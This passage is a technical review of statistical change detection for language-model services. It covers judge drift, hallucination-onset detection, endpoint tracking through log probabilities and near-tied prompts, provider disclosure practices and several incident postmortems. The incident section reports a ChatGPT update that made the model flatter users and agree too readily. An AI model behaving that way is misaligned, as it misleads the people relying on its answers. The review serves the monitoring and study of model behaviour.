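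On the same anchor stream, Li also tried the common practice of using a z-test at the 5% level to compare a rolling window with the baseline after every new observation. This gave a false alarm in 75% of unchanged HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of unchanged TL;DR streams. A 5% test repeated on 27 independent samples would give a false alarm about as often, and each stream had 240 anchor checks. The Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM, gave a false alarm in 8% of unchanged HelpSteer2 streams after Li calibrated it on 60 unchanged streams, but it detected the change to a more lenient judge in only 8% of streams.

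Li's method gives a verdict but doesn't estimate the size of the change, although the data would allow it, and neither alarm depends on how precise such an estimate would be. If the product scores have fallen by 0.15 and the anchor scores by 0.10, the product itself has declined by about 0.05, provided the judge has become equally strict on both. With the stricter prompt, the median anchor alarm comes 370 items after the change, when the operator has about 111 expensive scores of new outputs and 74 of anchors. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of the difference is about 0.04, nearly as large as the decline. The assumption of equal strictness is also doubtful, because the judge under the stricter prompt repeated its original score on only 45% to 78% of HelpSteer2 items, depending on the criterion.

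### Learning what to look for

Li's criteria are fixed in advance, but operators often do not know what will change. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) illustrates this with an experiment that split the training of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, into healthy and damaged branches at a known step. The experimenters monitored the effective rank of the model's internal representations, roughly the number of independent directions in use. A monitor that checked only for the usual fall in rank missed the branch with duplicated training data. Monitors that checked for both rises and falls detected every kind of damage within 10 to 60 steps, with no false alarm before step 140. The false alarm rate is still very uncertain because there were only three runs of each kind.

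Text can change in many more than two directions. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that updates its scoring function as data arrive. Before each item $X_t$, the monitor chooses a witness function $f_t$, a score that should be higher after the change than before. The return on the bet is the item's score minus $\bar f_t$, the average score of 30 calibration items from before the change. An e-detector combines these returns, using the factor $1 + 0.5\,[f_t(X_t) - \bar f_t]$ for each item. Because the monitor must choose $f_t$ without using $X_t$ or the calibration items, no choice has a positive expected return while nothing has changed, apart from the error in the calibration average.

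To find a witness function, the monitor guesses a change point in the past stream and trains a classifier to distinguish the items before it from those after it. One version of the classifier uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces to summarise each item. Another uses a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions about each item. To produce the questions, the language model lists keyphrases for every past item, a clustering program groups the keyphrases into topics, and the language model turns the topics whose frequency has changed most into questions.

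Zhou and colleagues tested this on restaurant reviews, bird photographs and clinical notes. Each review stream had 50 normal reviews before the change and 300 reviews after it. The share that mentioned the restaurant's ambience rose from 52% to 88%. The bird streams were the same length. In some, the share of photographs showing yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%, and in others the share showing white crowns rose from 30% to 95%. The clinical streams used doctors' edits to notes drafted by an AI scribe, with 100 notes from before a known update in February 2026 and up to 150 from after it. The supplier had not said what the update changed.

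On review and bird streams with no change, the average run lengths were consistent with or longer than their nominal values. Zhou and colleagues measured delay as the mean number of items from the change to the alarm or the end of the stream, so a missed change in a review stream counts as a delay of 300 items. On the reviews, the question-based monitor was only slightly slower than one that was given the average difference between the old and new reviews, and faster than all the others. A fixed monitor that was given a written description of the ambience change did surprisingly badly, because the description translated poorly into a direction in the embedding space.

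An average of the question-based and embedding-based detectors was fastest on the bird data. On the clinical notes, this average and the embedding-based detector were fastest. The update had altered the whole structure of the notes, a change that embeddings capture more easily than a few questions do.

The questions were still useful for diagnosis. Across 18 clinical streams, questions about unneeded material in the drafts, or about edits that removed it, applied to 79% of notes before the update and 60% after it. The doctors also reported that the drafts had become more concise. These percentages are a kind of size estimate, but Zhou and colleagues calculated them afterwards from the known date of the update, and their precision did not affect the alarm. They probably overstate the change on average, because the monitor selects questions whose answers appear to have changed a lot.

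Thirty calibration items are very few for a monitor that has to run for a long time. If a fixed witness function's scores have a standard deviation of 0.22, as in one of the simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the average over 30 calibration items has a standard error of 0.04. If that average is one standard error too low, the logarithm of each bet's wealth rises by about 0.014 per item although nothing has changed. A false alarm then typically comes within about 650 items, even at a nominal average run length of 10,000.

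The average run length over all calibration sets can still exceed 10,000, as it did in the simulation, because a set with the opposite error hardly ever causes a false alarm. But an operator has only one calibration set, so this average is a poor guide to how often their monitor will raise false alarms. A monitor that keeps changing its witness function should be less affected, since the calibration error changes too.

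### Changes within a single answer

A language model can also start to hallucinate partway through an answer. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) treats this as a change-point problem. The observations are tokens, the words or word fragments that a model produces one at a time, and the change point is the first token that human annotators marked as hallucinated. Itkin did not introduce these changes, but the annotations show where they occur in 943 of 2,700 answers from the RAGTruth dataset.

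The detectors see 33 measurements per token, including the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words. Itkin estimates that these measurements carry 3.5 units of evidence per token after the onset. At an average run length of 100 tokens, Lorden's first-order bound on the delay is therefore

$$\frac{\ln 100}{3.5} \approx 1.3 \text{ tokens.}$$

The real detectors were much slower.

| Detector | Mean delay for onsets caught | Share of onsets caught |
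|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear classifier, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with a CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The recurrent network reads the tokens in order and keeps a running summary of them. Most of its advantage over the linear classifier came from better scores for individual tokens, and accumulating the evidence with a CUSUM made a smaller difference.

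The delay of 11 to 13 tokens is an average over only the onsets that the recurrent network caught, fewer than a third of the total, whereas Lorden's bound concerns all changes. When Itkin counts each missed onset as a delay lasting to the end of the answer, the mean delay is 56 to 66 tokens. Even a delay of 11 to 13 tokens is long compared with the hallucinations, which last about 11 tokens on average, so the false statement is often complete by the time the alarm sounds. False alarms are also frequent, at one every 100 tokens. If they come at a steady rate, an answer without hallucinations has a 70% chance of setting one off if it is 120 tokens long, which is about the average length.

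Itkin attributes much of the gap to information that the detector does not use. The recurrent network's score captures only 0.78 of the 3.5 units of evidence per token, which raises the predicted delay from 1.3 to 5.9 tokens. Rescaling the score does not change this figure. A measure of how far repeated answers contradict one another added new evidence, but the trained score did not use it. The remaining factor of two arises because neighbouring scores are strongly correlated and the streams are too short for the asymptotic formulas to hold.

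The bound of 1.3 tokens assumes independent measurements. Itkin accepts that dependence would make this bound too optimistic and concludes that the true gap is at least as large as the reported one. But if the best possible delay is longer than 1.3 tokens, the detectors are closer to it than they appear, so the true gap seems to be smaller than reported.

None of these detectors estimates the size of the change. Size could naturally be measured by the length of the hallucinated passage or the number of false claims in it, but both are still unknown when a fast detector raises the alarm.

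### Conversations that deteriorate without a scheduled change

All the experiments so far had stable data from before the change. Şenol (2026) planned to collect such data too in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*. Each stream was a 100-turn dialogue in which a model had to keep track of something, such as the stock in several warehouses, and answer a question with an exact answer at every turn. For each model, the questions became harder or easier at scheduled turns in 18 dialogues and stayed equally difficult in the other 12. Şenol intended to use those 12 to set alarm thresholds that would give a 5% false alarm rate.

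Accuracy also fell in the dialogues that were supposed to be stable. All three models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, answered about 60% of questions correctly in the first five turns and about 10% after turn 20. Even when every question was easy, they got 10% to 14% right over the last 80 turns. When Şenol replaced the conversation history with a verified summary of the current state, the models got 82% to 86% right on the same kind of dialogue.

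The baseline dialogues contained a collapse in accuracy larger than the scheduled changes, which ruined the calibration. For detectors that monitored accuracy, most settings had no threshold that met the 5% limit. Detectors that monitored signals available without the correct answers caught at most 11% of the scheduled changes within 33 turns. Some of these signals moved in a misleading direction. For GPT-4o-mini, the similarity between repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98 while accuracy collapsed, presumably because the model was reasoning consistently from a wrong record of the state.

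Şenol then repeated the test on the dialogues with verified summaries, where only the scheduled changes remained, using rules developed on GPT-4o-mini. A CUSUM on accuracy detected the change in 6 of 18 changed dialogues for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma within 33 turns. A rule based on the coherence of the reasoning detected it in 11 for Llama and 16 for Gemma, but it also raised false alarms in 6 of the 12 unchanged dialogues for Llama and 3 of the 12 for Gemma.

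The monitor's design was part of the problem. It averaged accuracy over 20 turns and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, and some changes came at turn 34. A later version without this restriction detected 13 to 15 of the 18 changed dialogues for each model. It also raised false alarms in 3 of the 12 unchanged Llama dialogues.

The more basic limit is the length of a dialogue. Suppose the monitor averages $W$ turns from each of $m$ dialogues. Let $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ be the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong mark before and after the change. For a false alarm probability of 5% and a detection probability of 80%, Şenol shows that the drop in accuracy must be at least about

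$$\frac{1.64\,\sigma_0 + 0.84\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{mW}}.$$

With an initial accuracy of 80% and a window of 20 turns, the smallest detectable change is 24 percentage points for one dialogue, 10 for six dialogues and 5 for 18. These figures assume a single look at the data. Allowing for repeated looks from turn 34 to the end raises them to 38, 15 and 9 points. The scheduled changes were between 10 and 30 points, so a single dialogue was usually too short to detect them.

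Pooling dialogues helps with both detection and estimation, since the standard error of the estimated size also falls as $1/\sqrt{mW}$, but it does not correct a wrong baseline. With the full history, comparing accuracy before and after turn 51 measures the general collapse together with the scheduled change. To isolate the scheduled change, an operator would have to compare turn 51 with the same turn in normal dialogues, just as a monitor for a system with daily cycles compares each hour with the same hour on other days. Şenol did not estimate the size of the scheduled changes as part of the monitoring, and the precision of such estimates had no influence on the alarms.

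### An experiment to compare joint and separate designs

None of these studies compares a joint design with a separate one. Each stops the monitor based on evidence for a change, and none checks how accurately the operator could estimate the size of the change at that point.

Some recent work combines parts of the two tasks. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) uses an e-detector in which the e-process with the largest value also indicates when the change happened, so the alarm and the estimated change point come from the same calculation. This method does not estimate the size of the change. Xie suggests applying change detection to the scores already used to calibrate a model's uncertainty, which would at least let both tasks share data.

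*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) focuses on estimating the size of a change. The experimenters fine-tuned models on advice with a known share of harmful examples and measured the effect with a behavioural test that reports the precision of its estimates. When the harmful share was 75%, one model drifted by 30 percentage points with its reasoning switched off, but the same test did not show the drift with reasoning switched on. The test has no stopping rule, but the experiment provides changes of known strength, which a comparison of joint and separate designs needs. The result also suggests that such a comparison should keep the reasoning setting fixed.

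The existing streams are also too short for such a comparison. Li's streams end 900 items after the change, when the expensive judge has scored only about 270 of the new outputs. Zhou and colleagues use review streams that end after 300 items. Estimating the assistant's rise from 5% to 8% with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 2,900 marked conversations, so a test on streams this short would mostly show that every design is imprecise.

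Longer streams can be simulated with little extra scoring. Li scored every item once and then simulated all the streams from the stored scores. An experimenter could do the same with an old version of an assistant that fails on, say, 5% of a large set of prompts and a new version that fails on 10%. Each stream would draw marks from the old version before the change point and from the new one after it. The true size of the change would be known exactly, because it is the difference between the failure rates in the two stored sets. Drawing only 60% of the later marks from the new version would produce a rise of 3 percentage points, and drawing 20% would produce a rise of 1 point.

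At least four designs belong in the comparison.

| Design | Alarm | Report of the size |
|---|---|---|
| Plain separate | when the CUSUM crosses its threshold | at the alarm |
| Delayed separate | a fixed number of conversations after the crossing | at the alarm |
| Joint | when the grid rule of Dayanik and colleagues stops | at the alarm |
| Separate with follow-up | when the CUSUM crosses its threshold | when the standard error reaches a target |

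The delayed design is the essential control because a joint rule will usually wait longer than a plain CUSUM. The joint rule has an advantage only if it estimates the size more accurately than a CUSUM that waits equally long on average, for example because it waits longer in the streams where the size is still unclear. The follow-up design shows how much of the estimation problem disappears when data collection continues after the alarm.

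All four designs should have the same average run length, set by simulation. They should also use the same estimator and the same prior for the size, so that only the stopping rules differ. Using three candidate sizes keeps the grid rule's calculation manageable. Some streams should have a true size that falls between the candidates.

The main result would be the typical error of the size estimate at a given mean delay, and the number of extra failures users see before the alarm. If the errors are roughly normal, 1,000 streams per condition determine the root mean squared error to within about 2%. A one-sixth reduction in observations, like the one calculated earlier for two fixed hypotheses, corresponds to a difference of about 9% in error, so this is precise enough to detect it.

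Estimating the probability of a false alarm requires separate streams in which the model is unchanged. Şenol points out that if none of $n$ such streams raises an alarm, the 95% upper limit on that probability is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. The limit is 78% with two streams and falls below 5% only with 59 or more.

The first round should use independently drawn marks, because the joint rule is optimal only under that assumption. Later rounds could use complete conversations, in which failures cluster, and a baseline estimated from a few hundred conversations. Both changes would tend to make the joint rule stop too soon. A final round could change the judge as well as the assistant and give every design the same anchors. A joint design could then continue until it had estimated the assistant's own decline precisely, while Li's rule would indicate only that the judge had changed.

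## Observation of live services and incident reports

Outside observers of a live service have to infer from its outputs when it changed, and providers rarely confirm the inference.

In the best-known early study, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023) compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. The provider had labelled the versions as different, so the researchers had to measure the change but did not have to detect it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that this approach takes thousands of queries. A later project, DailyBench, ran a benchmark on five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

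### A one-letter prompt every hour

The method that Chauvin and colleagues published in December 2025 costs a few cents a year. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities with each answer. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% of the reachable endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves one model) did so. The observer sends the letter "x", requests one token of output, and records the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates.

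These values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, because other requests in the same batch and differences between machines affect the calculation. The test therefore compares averages over many responses. If $\bar a_i$ is the average log probability of token $i$ in the first set of responses, $\bar b_i$ its average in the second, and $m$ the number of different tokens seen, the test statistic is

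$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |\bar a_i - \bar b_i|.$$

If three tokens average −0.5, −1.6 and −2.9 in one set and −0.5, −1.7 and −2.5 in the other, $S$ is about 0.17. When a token is missing from a response, the observer fills in the lowest value in that response. To test whether chance could explain $S$, the observer repeatedly splits all the responses into two groups at random and counts how often the groups differ by at least $S$.

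Chauvin and colleagues validated the test on five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They made 58 altered versions of each model by fine-tuning it on 1 to 512 examples, deleting some of its weights, or adding random noise to them. Each test used ten responses per prompt from each version. The score in the table is the probability that a changed pair gives a larger statistic than an unchanged pair, so guessing would score 0.5.

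| Method | Score (95% interval) | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Text of answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap heavily, so the new method's clearest advantages over the algebra questions are its lower cost and greater sensitivity to small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions required the deletion of about one in 16 for reliable detection. All three methods were poor at detecting low-rank fine-tuning, which adjusts a model through a small set of added parameters. In one model, a single low-rank step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a full fine-tuning step.

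Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 live endpoints from 10 providers hourly for more than four months and collected 1.7 million responses. Their alarm rule compares the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. It reports a change when $S$ is above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of the 37, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be more stable.

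The laboratory results do not apply directly to this rule. An $S$ of 1.0 means that token probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so the rule misses many changes that the original test would detect. The rule's false alarm rate is also unknown, because no one knows which changes really occurred.

The rule also uses only recent data. After an abrupt change that raises $S$ to a peak of 1.5, the statistic reaches 1.0 in about 16 hours, peaks after 24 hours and returns to its normal level after 48. If the same log probabilities drifted by 2 units over 30 days, adjacent windows would differ by only 0.07 and the rule would never raise an alarm. CUSUM, which Chauvin and colleagues mention as an alternative, would accumulate evidence of such a drift if its baseline were fixed.

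In June and July 2025, they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details and did not confirm any particular change, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

### Prompts with two equally likely answers

Most endpoints do not return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a test that needs only the output tokens. The test uses prompts, called border inputs, for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied.

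The test depends on the temperature, $\tau$, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses among tokens. If two tokens have scores $z_1$ and $z_2$, the odds of choosing the first over the second are $e^{(z_1-z_2)/\tau}$. Tied tokens each have a probability of 50% at any temperature. If an update then raises the first token's score by 0.01, its probability rises to 50.25% at a temperature of 1, to 73% at 0.01, and to more than 99.9% at 0.001.

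Chauvin and colleagues derive this from a general model of small changes. If the old parameters are $\theta_0$, the new ones are

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 + \varepsilon h,$$

where $h$ is a direction of length one and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the step. With $n$ independent samples of the first token, the best test misses the change with a probability close to

$$P\big(Z \le q_\alpha - \varepsilon\sqrt{n}\,R(h)\big).$$

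Here $Z$ is a standard normal variable and $q_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a false alarm probability of 5%. The signal-to-noise ratio $R(h)$ measures the effect of the step on the token probabilities relative to their sampling noise.

For two tied tokens at temperature $\tau$, $R(h)$ is $g/(2\tau)$, where $g$ is the rate at which the step moves their scores apart. To keep misses at 5% as well, $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}\,R(h)$ must be about 3.3. If the step changes the gap between the scores by 0.01, this takes about 430,000 samples at a temperature of 1 but only 43 at 0.01. Without a tie, lowering the temperature towards zero increases the number of samples needed, because the model gives the same token almost every time, before and after the step, and $R(h)$ tends to zero.

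Exact ties should be extremely rare in theory, but rounding and the fluctuations described above make near-ties behave like ties. To find them, Chauvin and colleagues send short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce different first tokens. They found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They collect 50 reference samples for each prompt they keep.

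Later tests draw three new samples from each of five prompts and compare the old and new token frequencies by total variation distance, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. On altered open models, this method scored 0.9 on the same scale as before, and hourly monitoring cost $2.20 a year. The best competing method that uses only text output scored 0.61 at that price and cost $67 a year to reach 0.88.

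They then monitored 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. Eight endpoints met this condition. Hourly monitoring would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

The four-day requirement makes up for the small samples. When two tokens are equally likely, three samples agree one time in four by chance, which alone puts that prompt's distance at 0.5. But confirming a change then takes four days, and the requirement excludes changes near the start or end of the study.

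Only one of the eight detections matches a public record for the same endpoint. On January 29, Together AI's changelog recorded that requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters would go to a different model with 14 billion. Two more detections, on other providers' endpoints, involved a DeepSeek model that Together AI had replaced on January 23. The paper suggests a similar replacement at those providers, but Together AI's changelog is only indirect evidence for it.

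Eight changes in 23 days on 53 endpoints is a rate of 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log probability study. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be between 1 and 5. The two studies also used different endpoints and alarm rules.

### Detectable changes and large changes

A large value of either statistic shows that a change is easy to detect, not that it matters to users. Border inputs exaggerate small changes by design. The update that shifted a score by 0.01 changed the token's probability by a quarter of a percentage point at a temperature of 1, but produced a distance of about 0.5 near temperature zero. At that distance, the model always produces one of two tokens that were previously tied. A distance near 1 means that the model no longer produces either token, which suggests a bigger change, but the failure rate still can't be inferred from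 it.

The log probability statistic can mislead in a different way when tokens change but their probabilities stay the same, as happened on one endpoint of the provider Chutes. Chauvin and colleagues think this was a superficial change in the tokenizer, the program that converts between text and tokens.

Suppose the top three tokens have log probabilities of −0.5, −2 and −4, and three new tokens replace them with the same values. The old tokens are missing from the new responses and the new tokens from the old responses, so the observer fills in −4 for each missing value. This makes $S$ 1.83, well above the alarm level of 1.0, although the model's probabilities have not changed.

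The opposite error may be more dangerous. An assistant could become much more willing to give harmful medical advice without much change in the first token after the letter "x". Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could shorten answers without affecting the first token, but they expect most realistic changes to affect it because fine-tuning and similar operations alter all the weights. Even so, a more harmful change need not produce a larger $S$.

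They also write that their framework could be extended to measure the size of a change. To use $S$ to estimate the size of a change in behaviour, someone would first have to establish how $S$ relates to failure rates. They varied their altered models by the number of training steps or deleted weights, not by the effect on users.

The paper recommends running the cheap test frequently and investigating more thoroughly when it raises an alarm, which is a separate design with follow-up. A company that can roll back the change can then measure the difference offline, but an outsider usually can't get the old version back. Measuring a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 8% with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 4,800 marked answers from each version, so an outsider must have collected the old version's answers before the alarm.

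### What providers disclose

If providers announced their changes, an outsider would know the change point and need to estimate only the size. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) studied such disclosures in August 2026 in *Silent Updates*. They define a silent update as a change that materially affects users and is not publicly disclosed. They applied a 29-question scorecard to the public documents of nine companies that sell access to their own models. They also scored seven hosts that serve other companies' models.

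The average company scored 16.4 points out of a possible 37, from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

| Practice | Companies |
|---|---|
| Gives models dated or numbered identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in release notes | 2 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |

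The disclosure that matters most here is documentation of behaviour changes in existing versions. Abraham and Bucknall give the number of companies that provide it as three in one place and four in another. Companies announce new models and prices much more consistently.

A provider can change a model without changing its name. DeepSeek kept the identifier "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot discloses which dated version the chatbot uses. Abraham and Bucknall argue that it is technically possible to link evaluations to served models. The host Replicate identifies each deployment by a code computed from its contents, so an auditor can check that a deployment is the one that was evaluated.

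A single rater assigned the scores, although a co-author then audited the evidence. The study measures disclosure, so a low score does not show that a company changes its models often. Outsiders need repeated benchmarks to estimate the size of a change, but six of the nine companies have contract terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it.

Abraham and Bucknall propose disclosure rules with three kinds of trigger. A shift in capabilities or refusals above a set threshold would require a new evaluation. A measurable drift in behaviour on a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. Any change to components such as system prompts, safety filters or the computation allowed per answer would require a dated public record. A regulator can enforce the third rule without statistics, but enforcing the first requires an estimate precise enough to show whether a change exceeds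 the threshold.

### How three incidents came to light

Companies can see their own changes but may not notice the effects. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces complaints about its coding tool to three changes in the product around the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an earlier series of faults. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily.

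| Change | In effect | How the company noticed | Published size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | tests before release, then complaints | "slightly lower intelligence" |
| Claude Code: loss of earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | complaints | none |
| Claude Code: limits on answer length | April 16 to 20, 2026 | tests with prompt lines removed | 3% drop on one evaluation |
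| Claude: requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 to September 4, 2025 | complaints | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| ChatGPT: excessive agreement | from April 24, 2025; rollback began April 28 | early use and user feedback | none |

The first Claude Code change reduced the default amount of reasoning. Anthropic chose this because long delays made the program appear frozen, and announced it inside the product. Its tests had already detected a small loss in quality, but the company misjudged how users would weigh that loss against faster answers, and reversed the decision after 34 days.

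The second change was a bug in how the program deleted the model's old reasoning. The program was supposed to do this once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but it did so at every turn for the rest of the session. As a result, the model lost the record of why it had taken earlier steps. The bug passed code reviews and automated tests. Two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce, and finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. No number of tests on new sessions could have revealed it.

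The third change added limits on message length to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives. Several weeks of tests had found no loss. During the investigation, Anthropic removed individual lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations. This experiment both revealed the problem and measured its size, with one evaluation showing a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic reversed the change in the April 20 release.

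The 3% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic gives neither a margin of error nor the number of evaluations. If it had run ten evaluations with a standard error of 2 percentage points each, and the prompt had no effect, the largest drop among them would average about 3 points. Chance is a less likely explanation because the score dropped on both models. However, the drop was measured on only one test set, and the loss in users' own work may differ.

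By Anthropic's dates, only the first two of the three changes overlapped, from March 26 to April 7, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes all three as overlapping. None was in effect between April 10 and April 16. The changes also affected different users. A single estimate of the decline over the whole period would have mixed several levels of quality, as in the earlier example of a faulty release and a partial repair.

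Anthropic began investigating in early March but found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and its evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. Complaints are a slow way to detect a change, as a rough calculation shows. If a company receives 100 independent complaints a day and accepts one false alarm a year, the first-order formula gives a detection time of about 48 days for a 5% increase in complaints and about three days for a 20% increase. Complaints also tend to cluster after publicity, which slows detection further.

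### Rare faults and the wrong measure

The 2025 incident also began with complaints from users, who reported worse answers from early August. Anthropic started investigating only late in the month, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. In a series of public status notices, *Model output quality* (2025), the company credited detailed user reports with helping it isolate the bugs.

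InfoQ (2025) lists three faults from the postmortem. One sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. A configuration error corrupted some outputs from three models for periods of a few days to just over a week. A compiler bug affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The symptoms varied between hardware platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause.

Chauvin and colleagues (2026) write that these problems went unnoticed for weeks although they affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at their peak. But that peak came on August 31, only four days before the fix. According to Anthropic, the routing fault affected 0.8% of requests at first, and its impact began to grow on August 29.

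The share of requests misrouted strongly affects how quickly a monitor of overall quality can detect the fault. If a misrouted request fails half the time instead of 5% of the time, misrouting 0.8% of requests raises the overall failure rate only to 5.36%. By the first-order formula, a CUSUM designed for that rate and with an average run length of 10,000 would need about 69,000 marked requests to detect the rise. Misrouting 16% of requests raises the rate to 12.2%, and a CUSUM designed for that rate would need about 230. A separate monitor for the affected servers would need only 11 marked requests from them, which would arrive within about 1,400 requests overall even when only 0.8% are misrouted.

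Anthropic's published percentages measure the share of requests the fault affected, not how much worse the answers became. The change in overall behaviour is the product of the two. In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Assuming that requests normally fail 5% of the time, the overall failure rate would rise by 0.8 points if misrouted requests failed 10% of the time, and by 7.2 points if they failed half the time. After the incident, Anthropic planned to run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

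OpenAI noticed its faulty update much faster. It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, 2025, and by Sunday it was clear the model's behaviour was unacceptable. The company changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday. It acted without waiting for a measurement of how much more agreeable the model had become, and it did not publish one.

This failure occurred even though OpenAI had data and a comparison group. Before the release, it had run an A/B test, in which some users receive the new version while others keep the old one. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. Flattering answers can earn more approval, so a larger A/B test with the same measure could have estimated an apparent improvement more precisely.

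The size of a change is much easier to measure when the behaviour is visible in stored text. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures that grew across several generations of models. The habit appeared without the failed evaluation that usually exposes a bug. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports OpenAI's finding that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. It also reports that one optional personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. These shares imply that the personality's responses had about 78 times as many mentions per response as all other responses.

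### What the incident reports leave out

In these accounts, companies usually detected a problem from one source and measured it with another, if they published a measurement at all. Most alarms came from users, while the size estimates came from prompt experiments, counts of affected requests or searches of old text. There is no sign that any company observed a harmful change for longer to get a better estimate, as a joint design might require.

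Current status notices follow the same order. The first entry in OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), dated October 27, announces an investigation and names three affected services, but doesn't give the cause or size of the degradation.

Incident reports are a poor guide to the usual size of a change. Suppose a company makes 100 harmful changes, 80 small and 20 large, and users notice 5% of the small ones and 80% of the large ones. The company then investigates four small changes and 16 large ones, so large changes make up 80% of the changes it investigates but 20% of all harmful changes. The same selection affects data on detection delays, because a change that nobody has noticed yet has no recorded delay.

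Most of the histories also lack a control. Complaints may fall after a company reverses a change because quality has recovered, but also because users have heard about the repair or switched to harder or easier tasks. Anthropic's prompt experiment avoided this problem by comparing the same models with and without particular lines of the prompt.

Complaints can also have several small causes rather than one large one. When OpenAI's team investigated reports that its coding tool had deteriorated, it found no conclusive large problem and attributed the reports to gradual shifts in behaviour and several smaller faults (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). A change-point model with a single date and size would describe such a case badly.

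Endpoint tracking could provide a less selective sample, because its alarms do not depend on complaints. An observer could store every endpoint's answers to a fixed set of prompts, then collect new answers after each alarm and mark both sets. Marking answers from endpoints without an alarm on the same dates would provide a control and could reveal changes the tracker missed.

Nobody knows in advance which endpoints will change, so the baseline would have to cover all 189. With 4,800 prompts per endpoint, that would be about 900,000 answers. The observer would have to mark only the answers from endpoints in the comparison. Some providers' terms of service might still prevent the study.
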